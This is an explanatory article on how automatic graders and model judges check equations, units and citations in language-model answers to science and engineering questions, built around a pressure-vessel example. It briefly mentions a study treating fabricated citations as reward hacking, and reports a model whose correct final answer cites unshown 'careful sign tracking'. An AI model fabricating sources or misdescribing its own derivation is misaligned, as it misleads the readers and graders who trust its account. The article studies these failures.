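# Checking equations, units and citations in scientific answers from language models

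## What can be checked in a scientific answer

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer scientific and engineering questions in prose that includes formulas, numbers and references. A grader is any automatic procedure that returns a verdict on such an answer, such as a few lines of computer algebra or a second language model. A judge is a grader that is itself a language model. The verdict may cover the whole answer or a single claim, which is a statement that can be true or false by itself.

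People used to do this marking by hand. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fuhsman, 2026) describes how assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of trials for search and question-answering systems, accepted an answer only if it answered the question and the accompanying document supported it. The first automatic graders mostly counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text, so they handled paraphrase poorly. *BioACE* also notes that model answers now read about as fluently as human writing, so factual accuracy is the bigger concern. Readers can therefore no longer rely on poor writing to spot a badly wrong answer.

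Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models write and run code for 436 textbook problems, so that anyone could compare the calculation with the prose around it. The strongest configuration, GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, got 97.6% right. One task, about an emissions plume on an overcast night, required Turner's published dispersion coefficients. GPT-5.5 named Turner's coefficients but computed with Briggs's, so a reader who checked only the name of the method would have accepted the answer. Sixteen model configurations tried the task three times each, and 2 of the 48 attempts succeeded. This is a single task, which Ran and colleagues exclude from their statistics.

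Checking only the final answer also misses many errors. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) recomputed the arithmetic shown in eleven models' solutions to engineering problems. For the worst model, the check flagged a calculation that did not follow from its own numbers in 23% of the solutions with correct final answers. A domain expert upheld 171 out of 189 of the check's flags. Gull and colleagues also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers. Their rule-based checks caught none of them, and four judges labelled at most about a third as errors. Checking each claim matters because a reader who applies a misstated rule to the next problem repeats the error.

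### A constructed example

Later sections return to the following constructed example. A thin-walled cylindrical vessel holds gas at a pressure p of 2 MPa (megapascals, a unit of force per area). Its radius r is 0.5 m, its wall thickness t is 10 mm, and the allowable stress in the wall is 80 MPa. Is the vessel safe?

The gas stretches the wall in two directions. If we cut a length L of the cylinder lengthwise into two half-shells, the gas pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2rL, and two strips of wall with a total area of 2tL hold them together. The stress around the circumference, or hoop stress, is therefore pr/t. If we cut the cylinder crosswise instead, the gas pushes on a disc of area πr² and a ring of wall with an area of about 2πrt resists, so the stress along the axis is pr/(2t), half the hoop stress. The vessel's safety depends on the larger stress, which is 2 × 0.5 / 0.01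 = 100 MPa. This exceeds 80 MPa, so the vessel is unsafe.

Suppose a model answers that the stress in the wall of a thin-walled cylinder is pr/(2t), which here comes to 50 MPa, and concludes that the vessel is safe because the allowable stress is 80 MPa. It cites two papers for the formula, one of which does not exist. The other is about cylinders buckling under external pressure and contains nothing on vessels under internal pressure.

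A prompt like this one is high-risk because it meets two necessary conditions: a wrong answer can cause harm, and the asker cannot easily spot the error. A student with the solutions at the back of the book meets neither condition. An engineer who designs pressure vessels would meet the first but would probably notice the missing factor of two. But people mostly ask for a formula when they don't know it, so they usually can't spot such an error easily.

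### Five questions

"Is the answer right?" is really several questions, and a different kind of check settles each.

1. Is the equation right?
2. Are the quantity and its unit right?
3. Does the cited work exist?
4. Does the cited work support the claim?
5. Does the equation apply to this case?

Different checks give different verdicts on the vessel answer. Its unit is correct, since pressure times length over length is a pressure, but a unit check can't detect a stray factor of two. The arithmetic is also correct for the formula used, although the resulting 50 MPa is not the stress that matters. Textbooks on the subject give pr/(2t) as the axial stress, but it is wrong as the hoop stress. A grader that compares it with pr/t will reject it, while one that only looks for a known thin-cylinder formula will accept it. The first cited source does not exist, and the second exists but supports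 nothing in the answer.

Some existing graders assess these questions separately. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), an evaluation in fusion physics, checks numbers against a tolerance, assesses units separately, and checks symbolic answers with a computer-algebra system. It counts a wrong unit or a wrong equation as a critical error. The judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) classifies each citation as real, fabricated or unverifiable, and is instructed not to grade whether the work supports the claim next to it. The citation half of BioACE grades that support, using the claim and the cited abstract.

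Whether a formula applies is the easiest thing to overlook, because an answer can pass every other check and still fail this one. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that built the code-writing benchmark, studied this directly in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They took 72 physical mechanisms and wrote matched problems that differ by a single sentence. In one version the familiar formula holds, and in the other a stated condition rules it out. For example, when carbon dioxide doubles from 280 parts per million, a straight-line extrapolation gives an extra heating of 5.35 watts per square metre and the logarithmic formula gives 3.71, but both numbers have the right unit and look reasonable.

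Across 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when a condition in the problem was changed so that the familiar formula no longer applied. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value given by that formula, so many of the errors probably came from using it rather than from random miscalculation. Including the correct formula in the problem recovered most of the lost accuracy. Warning only that the standard formula fails recovered between 0.7 and 8.4 points.

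Asking the model to check the formula itself helped little. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was asked alongside each problem whether the standard formula held, it answered "no" for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it was valid, so these judgments carried some information. But among its wrong answers on the changed problems, about the same share matched the standard formula's value whether the model had called the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%). A statement in an answer that "this formula applies here" is therefore weak evidence about the calculation.

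On 46 related trap problems, every frontier model that Ran and colleagues tested with extended reasoning scored between 97% and 99%. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.0%. So on textbook problems, the best models rarely make this error when they reason at length, but it remains common in smaller models and quick answers. Even the best models' answers still need some checking, since GPT-5.5 did not solve the plume task reliably even with reasoning on.

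### Splitting an answer into claims

Before a grader can check claims, a system, usually a language model, has to extract them from the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that processes text sentence by sentence in three stages. Selection removes content that can't be verified, such as advice or opinion. Disambiguation identifies wording with more than one possible reading and discards the whole sentence if the context doesn't settle which is meant. Decomposition then breaks what remains into claims that can be understood on their own, with inferred context in square brackets to distinguish it from the original wording.

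For the vessel answer, this might yield four technical claims (the formula, the 50 MPa, the comparison with 80 MPa and the verdict "safe"), plus one claim for each citation. Two of the technical claims are true by themselves, since the formula gives 50 MPa with these numbers and 50 is less than 80. Scoring the answer by its share of true claims would therefore give it half marks on its engineering.

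The number of claims also depends on the splitting method. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 with one method to 32.9 with another. Some medical rules deliberately split less. For clinical cases, *MedSNIP* (2026) keeps a causal chain together as one claim. By that rule, "the stress is 50 MPa, which is below the limit, so the vessel is safe" would be judged as a single claim and found false, but the verdict would not show which link is faulty.

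Losing a claim's conditions is a more serious problem than odd counts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing splitter reduces this to the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and puts the date and the exclusion in separate fragments. The paper's own system keeps such conditions as qualifiers attached to a core claim and marks each part separately, so that one wrong year does not make the whole statement count as wrong. That seems fair for population figures, but less obviously so for engineering. For example, an answer might claim that pr/(2t) is the stress in a cylinder, with three qualifiers: thin wall, internal pressure and hoop direction. Only the last is wrong, so a grader that counts parts could give three-quarters credit to a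 formula that understates the stress by half.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test for whether a lost condition matters that avoids arguing over wording. The checker writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, fetches evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts. The omission is harmful if the added context changes the verdict. For example, a handbook will support "The stress in a thin-walled cylinder is pr/(2t)" because it gives that formula for axial stress. It will not support "The stress that decides whether a thin-walled cylinder is safe under internal pressure is pr/(2t)." A splitter that shortens the second claim to the first therefore makes a dangerous error look correct.

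Even when a claim keeps its condition, a model can fail to check it. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested claims in which the evidence supported the most prominent part but a less prominent condition failed, and found that models across families and sizes tended to accept them because of the prominent part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Worked solutions are also hard to split, because free-form reasoning often has no clear boundaries between steps. For that reason, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of every step.

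### With a key, with documents, with neither

How much a grader's verdict can be trusted depends on the information the grader had. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) distinguish three conditions, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records.

In the first condition, the judge gets the reference answer, also called the answer key, and a rule for how close is close enough, so it only has to compare answers. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as deciding whether an output is equivalent to the reference. With the key "100 MPa, unsafe", even a crude program can reject the vessel answer, but the comparison doesn't show which step failed or whether the cited papers exist. The key also has to be available and correct.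 Ran and colleagues audited an earlier atmospheric-science benchmark for their code-writing study and flagged 19 of its 67 question templates.

In the second condition, the judge gets retrieved material but no answer key. This is retrieval-augmented evaluation, in which the grader first fetches documents or records and then judges the claim against them. The verdict can only be as good as the retrieved material. A handbook page on thin cylinders contains both stress formulas, so the judge still has to work out which one the question calls for. Han and colleagues supplied at most eight passages per question, which is enough to look up one device but far too few to find a median over hundreds of papers.

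In the third condition, the judge has only the question and the answer, so it must solve the problem itself and may well use the same familiar formula as the answering model. Reliability differs greatly between the conditions, and "How graders err with and without an answer key" gives the figures.

A program can recompute displayed arithmetic or compare the units on two sides of an equation without an answer key or a judge. *SciIF* (2026) runs rule-based checks like these first and uses a judge only when a rule does not apply or cannot parse the output.

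### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it marks correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it marks wrong. In the vessel case, a false acceptance could put an overstressed vessel into service, while a false rejection would mean that somebody has to check a sound answer again. The section "Using verdicts that may be wrong" covers how to weigh the two errors.

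Here are invented counts for a grader that marks 100 answers, of which 20 are in fact correct.

| | Grader marks correct | Grader marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The grader accepted 8 of the 80 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 10%, and rejected 4 of the 20 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 20%. The grader's verdicts put the answering model's accuracy at 24%, when it is actually 20%.

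The grader's verdicts agree with the truth on 88 answers out of 100, but a grader that marked every answer as wrong would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both sets of verdicts kept their totals but were independent. Here Pₑ is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656, so κ is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), about 0.65. A grader that rejects everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

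Kappa is risky to compare between studies because it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers as well as on the grader. If the grader's error rates stay at 10% and 20% but only 5% of the answers are correct, agreement rises slightly, to 89.5%, while kappa drops to about 0.39. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main table because its test sets are deliberately unbalanced. A kappa figure is hard to interpret without the two error rates and the share of correct answers.

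## When two equations count as the same

Suppose the answer key for the pressure vessel gives the hoop stress as pr/t. One model writes p·r/t, another writes 2pr/(2t), and a third writes pD/(2t), where D is the diameter. All three are right, but a grader that compares characters rejects them. The right way to compare equations depends on what "the same" means, and there are at least four possible standards.

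### Four standards of sameness

The strictest standard is string identity, where two answers match only if they have the same characters in the same order. It is easy to compute, but it rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. It can also accept a mismatch, because one string can have two meanings. An engineer who writes pr/2t usually means pr/(2t), but a program that follows the ordinary order of operations divides pr by 2 and then multiplies by t. For the vessel, this gives a result 10,000 times too small.

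Two expressions are algebraically equal when they have the same value for every value of their variables, as sin²x + cos²x and 1 do. Most symbolic checks test for this, but the test is sometimes too strict. If a question asks for an antiderivative of 2 sin x cos x (a function whose derivative is that expression), both sin²x and −cos²x are correct, but they differ by 1, so they are not algebraically equal. A grader can compare the derivatives of the two answers instead, which also accepts answers that omit the "+ C". But if a question asks for the height of a falling ball, the constant is the starting height, so comparing derivatives would accept an answer that gets that height wrong.

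Some expressions are equal only under an assumption. √(x²) equals x when x is 3, but when x is −3, √(x²) is 3. If x is the radius of a vessel, it can't be negative, so the two expressions are interchangeable. SymPy, a free computer-algebra library that many graders use, allows a variable to be any complex number unless the programmer restricts it, so it does not reduce √(x²) to x by default. The restriction is usually in the wording of the problem, which a program that only compares two answers doesn't have.

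Two formulas are physically equivalent if they make the same prediction, each under its own conventions. Textbooks write the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q − W or as ΔU = Q + W, where ΔU is the change in a gas's internal energy and Q is the heat that flows in. In the first version W is the work the gas does on its surroundings, and in the second it is the work the surroundings do on the gas. The two right-hand sides differ by 2W, so a symbolic check rejects the match. The grader has to know the definitions as well as the formula, because an answer that defines W as the gas's work on its surroundings and then writes Q + W is wrong, even though its formula matches a textbook's.

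Benchmark designers can avoid much of this by fixing the convention in the question. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. They ran a model on draft questions, read its responses for ambiguities and added the missing definitions. An answer under any other convention then counts as wrong. In one problem Kimi K3, an open-source model, derived the requested charge correctly and then multiplied it by the coupling constant e to get the more common form. It got no credit, because the question had fixed the normalisation. A grader that accepts anything convertible into the right answer would also have to accept m² when the question asks for m, which is a reason to be strict even when it seems harsh.

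### The symbolic check, step by step

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical symbolic check and applies it to 522 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

1. The program normalises the LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models write formulas. It removes the box around the final answer, expands shorthand such as \frac12 into \frac{1}{2}, and deletes spaces, thousands separators and words such as "degrees".
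2. It parses both answers, which means turning each string into a SymPy expression that records which operation applies to what.
3. It subtracts one expression from the other.
4. It runs SymPy's simplify function on the difference and accepts the answer if the result is 0.

For the vessel, the first two steps give pr/t for the key and pr/(2t) for the answer. The difference, pr/t − pr/(2t) = pr/(2t), is nonzero for any vessel under pressure, so the program rejects the answer. If the key were the axial stress, pr/(2t), the program would accept the same answer, so somebody still has to choose the right key.

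The check works well on equal answers written in different forms. One QFT-Bench problem has the reference answer 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², and Claude Opus 4.6 answered −12λ² + 12λ − 2. Expanding the first gives the second, so their difference simplifies to 0.

Each step can go wrong. Normalisation that deletes units would make 100 MPa and 100 kPa look identical, which hardly matters in a mathematics competition but is dangerous in engineering (see "What a unit check shows"). A parser that reads pr as a single variable will not match it with p times r. Whole equations are harder to compare than expressions. For example, σ = pr/t and σt = pr state the same relation, but moving everything to one side gives σ − pr/t and σt − pr, and the difference between these is not 0. Solving both equations for σ first fixes this.

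### When the difference does not simplify

If the difference between two expressions simplifies to 0, they are equal, apart from software bugs and points where one of them divides by zero. If it doesn't, they may still be equal, because the software applies a collection of rewriting rules and may lack the right one or take too long to find it. For example, √(5 + 2√6) and √2 + √3 are the same number, as squaring both shows, but a program without a rule for nested roots leaves their difference as it is. Better software can't remove this problem entirely. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every expression built from a fairly small set of ordinary functions, whether it is zero everywhere.

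A useful second test is to plug the same random values into both formulas and compare the results. A clear disagreement at a single valid point proves that the formulas differ. With the vessel's numbers, for example, pr/t gives 100 and pr/(2t) gives 50.

If two expressions agree at a randomly chosen value, that can be strong evidence that they are equal, though it is not proof. For example, two different polynomials in x, each of degree 10 or less, agree at no more than 10 values of x, because their difference has at most 10 roots. If the program tests one random integer between 1 and a million, the chance that it picks one of those values is at most 1 in 100,000. Testing a second integer, chosen independently, reduces the chance that the polynomials agree both times to at most 1 in 10 billion.

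The choice of test points matters because √(x²) and x agree at every positive x. Testing only positive values is fine if x is a radius, but not if x is a position on an axis, which can be negative. The choice also matters for approximations. For a cylinder of any thickness, the exact hoop stress at the inner surface is p(R² + r²)/(R² − r²), where r is the inner radius and R the outer. This gives 101 MPa for the vessel, so a grader with a 2% tolerance that tests only thin walls would count it as the same formula as pr/t. If the wall were as thick as the inner radius, the exact formula would give 3.3 MPa and pr/t would give 2 MPa. The two should count as the same only if the question is about thin walls, and the grader's author can choose the test points accordingly.

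*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares formulas numerically. It turns each candidate answer into a Python function and treats two answers as the same if their outputs match on five test inputs chosen in advance rather than at random.

### When the program cannot decide

Every grader needs a rule for answers that the program can't parse or simplify, and that rule determines which kind of grading error affects the score.

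Gulati and colleagues have the simplest rule. An answer counts as not equivalent if parsing fails, the comparison takes more than five seconds, or anything else goes wrong. This makes the check more prone to rejecting correct answers than accepting wrong ones, but the same answer nearly always gets the same verdict, and persuasive wording cannot get a wrong answer accepted.

In the benchmark *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), a model runs simulated experiments and has to work out the equation behind them. SymPy sometimes rejected correct equations because it couldn't parse notation such as np.pi, which is how Python's numerical library writes π. Chen and colleagues therefore added a judge and count a task as solved if either SymPy or the judge finds the model's equation equivalent to the correct one.

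This favours false acceptances. Suppose the symbolic check wrongly rejects 30% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, while the judge wrongly rejects 5% and wrongly accepts 6%. If their errors are independent, accepting either verdict cuts the false rejection rate to 1.5%, but the false acceptance rate is now the judge's 6% instead of zero. (These numbers are invented, and independence is optimistic, since an oddly written answer is probably hard for both.)

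Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, use a majority vote to decide on answers that fail a symbolic check. Fifteen models attempted 133 research-level problems with and without SageMath, a computer-algebra system, giving 3,990 answers. The symbolic check accepted 39.2% of them. Three judges from different companies voted on the rest, including answers that the check had parsed and found to be different. The judges overturned 747 rejections, about 31% of those they reviewed.

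If the judges were right, the symbolic check alone rejected 747 of about 2,311 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 32%, even though Snopov and Magai had told the models to answer in a form that SymPy can parse. Most of the answers that only the judges accepted were equivalent to the key but written in a different form.

A majority vote filters out a mistake made by one judge, but not one that all three share. The three agreed unanimously in 97.2% of cases, which is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Snopov and Magai also inspected 30% of these cases by hand and treated the human verdict as the truth. They warn that small gaps between models are fragile, since between 23% and 44% of the credited solutions were credited by the judges. The two best configurations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with SageMath, are only two problems apart.

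QFT-Bench falls back on a single judge, Claude Opus 5, when the symbolic check fails or is inconclusive. The judge receives the reference answer and a worked solution. Liu and colleagues report scores before and after this step, which shows how much depends on it:

| Model | Symbolic check alone (%) | After the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0 | 100.0 |
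| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 86.7 |
| GLM-5 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.0 | 74.7 |

Gemini-3.8-Flash has the highest symbolic score of all 39 models, 17 points above GPT-6.1-Sol, but its final score is slightly lower than GPT-6.1-Sol's. Three models in the table tie at 68.0% on the symbolic check, yet their final scores differ by up to 15 points. So the symbolic score partly measures how a model writes its answers, and a ranking based on it alone would be misleading.

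The judge's accuracy therefore matters. Three quantum field theory experts graded 60 randomly chosen responses, and Opus 5 agreed with them on 98%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6. Opus 5 disagreed with the experts on only one response, but with a sample this small, its true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 9%. The sample also came from all responses, and the judge may do worse on the difficult ones that the symbolic check leaves to it.

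QFT-Bench also rejects some correct physics on purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 found the right solutions to one problem but didn't put them in the required box, so it got no credit. Among the better half of the models, 31.5% of failures were responses that didn't give the requested answer in the requested form.

In all three benchmarks with a fallback, a judge can accept an answer the program rejected but can't reject one it accepted, so the fallback can only raise scores. This is reasonable when the program couldn't parse the answer, but riskier when it found that the formulas differ. If the vessel answer goes to a judge after failing the symbolic check, the judge may recognise pr/(2t) as a standard thin-cylinder formula and accept it. A safer design would first compare the two formulas at a few numerical points and send the answer to the judge only if the values match. This would still reject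 answers that use a different but legitimate convention, so it works best when the question specifies the convention. Some research groups instead train small models to judge equivalence, as covered in "Model judges trained for science".

These error rates also come from questions selected or rewritten to suit the checker. Snopov and Magai kept only problems whose answers they could convert into SymPy objects. Gulati and colleagues rewrote 221 of their 522 problems so that the answer became a single expression. One original problem was to find all integers n with a certain property, and the answer was "n = 1, or n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4". The new version is to find the sum of the first k such integers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3. Engineers' questions to a chatbot aren't rewritten this way, so parse failures are probably more common in ordinary use.

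### Partial credit for similar expressions

Some graders measure how far apart two expressions are rather than just returning "same" or "different". *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such score, the Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED), for 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids. The grader turns each expression into a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers and variables at the ends. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one tree into the other, and gives a higher score when fewer edits are needed.

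SEED also handles equations, moving all terms to one side before it builds the tree. It scores lists of values item by item and averages the results. For numbers, it converts units and allows a rounding tolerance.

SEED scores are typically 5 to 9 points higher than strict accuracy. Grok 4, the best model in the study, scored 36.0 on SEED, while experts marked 28.9% of its answers correct. Wang and colleagues compared five automatic metrics with expert ratings, and SEED had the highest rank correlation, at 0.90. SEED therefore ranks responses much as experts do, which makes it useful for comparing weak models that rarely get a whole problem right.

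But edit distance measures resemblance, and a small edit can be a serious mistake. pr/(2t) differs from pr/t by only one factor in the tree, so the vessel answer would count as a near miss. The exact thick-wall formula would score worse because it looks very different from pr/t, although it gives a stress within about 1% of the right one. Partial credit is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to use a formula. Someone designing the vessel needs to know whether the formula is right, and an average score doesn't show that.

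### Derivations without a reference answer

A correct final expression doesn't prove that the derivation is sound. Opus 4.6's answer of −12λ² + 12λ − 2 matched the key, but the line before it simplifies to a constant with no λ. The response attributed the change to "careful sign tracking" but didn't show that work. Liu and colleagues found correct answers whose derivations don't support them at an average rate of 7.2% across the 39 models. This figure is rough because they used Opus 5 to find the cases, and its judgments of derivations agreed with the experts' only 73% of the time.

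Without an answer key, the derivation is the main thing left to check. Gao and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can run programs, to do this on TPBench, a set of theoretical-physics problems. It reads a proposed solution step by step, writes and runs a SymPy script for each calculation, and compares the output with the result in the solution. It then judges the whole solution correct or incorrect. The agent checked an average of about eight steps per solution and wrote a script for 83% of them. In one cosmology problem, it recomputed an integral and found that the solution was off by a factor of σ, the width of the distribution.

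Gao and colleagues tested the agent as a way of choosing among 50 attempts at the same problem. The agent grades each distinct answer several times, and the answer with the best average is chosen. If several are close, the model compares them in pairs. On the 11 hardest problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average attempt was right 29.3% of the time. Choosing the most common answer solved 36.4% of the problems, and the agent's choice solved 54.5%. No way of choosing could have solved more than 63.6%, because none of the 50 attempts at the remaining problems was right. Asking the model whether each solution was correct, without scripts, solved 27.3%, slightly less than the average attempt.

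This is encouraging, but the agent solved only two more problems than choosing the most common answer did, six instead of four. On the 14 problems one level down, the agent solved ten and choosing the most common answer solved eleven. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent led eight to five on that level and tied on the hardest. So the agent probably helps, but how much is unclear. Gao and colleagues also note that part of the gain comes from rereading the solution one step at a time, rather than from SymPy. And choosing the best of 50 attempts is easier than deciding whether one particular answer is right, which is what a reader with a single answer needs to do.

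The agent can only check what SymPy can compute. Gao and colleagues list algebra, standard derivatives and integrals as checkable, and approximations and limits as partly checkable. The agent can't check general tensor calculations, which are needed for Einstein's theory of gravity, or advanced path integrals, which are needed for quantum field theory. It sometimes marked down correct steps of this kind because it couldn't verify them, which also led to false rejections.

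A SymPy check can also miss a wrong starting point. Suppose the model derived pr/(2t) in the vessel answer by cutting the cylinder crosswise. SymPy would confirm every calculation because the algebra is correct and the mistake is in the choice of cut.

### What a formal proof adds

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the claim in a formal language and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, so the result doesn't depend on whether a simplifier happens to succeed or on a judge's opinion. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in the kernel or a false assumption added as an axiom.

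Lean also requires assumptions to be explicit. For example, √(x²) = x can't be proved for every real number x, because it is false when x is negative, but the proof is easy once the statement includes the condition x ≥ 0. Lean can also be used to prove that two expressions are unequal, such as pr/t and pr/(2t) when p, r and t are all positive. A failed attempt to find a proof shows very little, since one may still exist.

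Translation takes the most work. Researchers are working on autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical statements into Lean or a similar language. Physics is harder to translate than mathematics because, as Liu and colleagues point out, its problems are less formally specified.

Lean also can't show that the formal statement matches the prose in meaning. A model could define the stress in the vessel wall as pr/(2t) and prove that it is below 80 MPa for the given numbers. The kernel would accept the proof because this formula gives 50 MPa. Smaller mismatches are easy to overlook. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a model could prove that pr/t is 0 when the wall has no thickness.

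Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is shorter. But for the vessel, that person has to know that the hoop stress is the one that matters.

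## What a unit check shows

A unit check is much simpler than a formal proof. A program works out what kind of quantity is on each side of an equation and rejects the equation if they differ. The check is fast and gives the same result every time, but it accepts many wrong formulas, including the one in the vessel answer.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or pressure, regardless of the unit. Mechanics needs three base dimensions, mass (M), length (L) and time (T), so a program can store any other mechanical dimension as three exponents. Speed is length divided by time, which gives (0, 1, −1). Force is mass times acceleration, or (1, 1, −2), and pressure is force divided by area, or (1, −1, −2). Problems about heat or electricity need extra entries for temperature and electric current.

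The program then applies these rules:

- Terms that a formula adds, subtracts or sets equal must have the same exponents.
- Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its exponents by that power.
- The argument of an exponential or a logarithm must be dimensionless, which means that all its exponents are zero.

The exponent in eˣ must have no units, because only quantities with the same units can be added. eˣ equals 1 + x + x²/2 and so on, so if x were a length, the sum would add a plain number to a length and an area. The argument of a logarithm must also have no units. If p₁ and p₂ are pressures, each term in ln p₂ − ln p₁ violates this rule, but the whole expression is correct because it equals ln(p₂/p₁), and the ratio has no units. A program that checks one term at a time will reject the expression unless it combines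 the logarithms first.

For the vessel, p has the exponents (1, −1, −2), and r and t both have (0, 1, 0). In pr/t the two lengths cancel, which leaves (1, −1, −2). Stress, like pressure, is a force per area, so it has the same exponents and the formula passes the unit check.

### Dimension errors, scale errors and wrong quantities

Suppose a model gives the stress as pr, without dividing by the wall thickness. The exponents are then (1, 0, −2), which represent a force per length, so the program rejects the formula. This is a dimension error, which changing the units cannot fix.

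In a scale error, the dimension is right but the number is wrong by a conversion factor. For the vessel, 2 MPa × 0.5 m / 10 mm is 0.1 MPa·m/mm. A metre is 1,000 millimetres, so this is 100 MPa. A model that drops the leftover m/mm reports 0.1 MPa and concludes that the wall could take 800 times the load. The dimension rules can't catch this, since metres per millimetre is a plain number. The program has to carry the units through the calculation and convert both results to the same unit before comparing the numbers. If it skips the conversion, it compares 0.1 with 0.1, finds a pressure on both sides and accepts the answer.

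The third kind of error is a wrong quantity that has the right dimension, such as the axial stress pr/(2t) in the vessel answer.

| Stress in the answer | Dimension test | Recalculation with units | Correct for the vessel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pr = 1 MPa·m | fails | passes | no |
| pr/t = 0.1 MPa | passes | fails | no |
| pr/(2t) = 50 MPa | passes | passes | no |
| pr/t = 100 MPa | passes | passes | yes |

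A program has to read a number correctly before it can check the units. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether models give the same value when a problem writes its quantities differently. Under strict scoring, a compressed 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 got 34.7% of 1,000 scientific-notation answers right. After a fixed rewrite of the outputs, it got 98.5% right, so strict scoring had marked hundreds of answers wrong because of notation alone. Only two answers were wrong by a power of ten.

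### How much the dimensions leave open

The Buckingham Π theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in 1914, gives the number of independent dimensionless combinations that a set of quantities allows. This equals the number of quantities minus the rank of a matrix in which each column lists one quantity's exponents for the base dimensions, such as mass, length and time. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns.

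The vessel problem has four quantities: the stress σ, p, r and t. The product σᵃpᵇrᶜtᵈ is dimensionless if a + b = 0, so that mass and time cancel, and c + d = 0, so that length cancels. The rank is 2, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 independent dimensionless combinations, σ/p and r/t. Dimensional analysis therefore shows that σ/p depends only on r/t, but not how. The hoop formula makes σ/p equal to r/t, the axial formula makes it half of that, and the exact thick-wall formula makes it another function of r/t. All three formulas pass a unit check, and so would σ = 17pr/t.

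Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, built a system that starts from this theorem and uses data to find which combinations matter. One of their test cases, fluid friction in a rough pipe, shows how large an error a unit check can miss. The friction factor, a dimensionless number that determines how much pressure the fluid loses along the pipe, depends on the Reynolds number Re (which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity) and on the wall roughness relative to the diameter. In their test data, the factor is 64/Re up to a Reynolds number of 3,000 and follows the Colebrook equation, which includes roughness, above that. Both formulas are dimensionally consistent, so either would pass a unit check. But at a Reynolds number of 100,000 and a roughness of 1% of the diameter, the Colebrook equation gives about 0.038 and 64/Re gives 0.00064. An engineer who used 64/Re here would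 underestimate the pressure loss by a factor of about 60.

### Where the program gets the dimensions

So far we have assumed that the program is given the meaning of each symbol. In a real answer, the meanings are in the prose, so a person or a program has to read it and assign the exponents. The same Greek letter can mean different things in different fields, and a wrong assignment makes every later step of the check unreliable.

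Cheng and colleagues give this job to a language model and then check its work. The model reads a description of the problem, lists the quantities and proposes exponents for each. The system then searches a collection of 247 records on physical quantities, each with a definition and its exponents. The search query leaves out the proposed exponents, presumably so that a wrong guess can't steer the search towards a record that agrees with it. A second model compares the proposal with the records and either accepts it or sends it back for revision. (Judges that check units from a prompt alone belong to "Model judges trained for science".)

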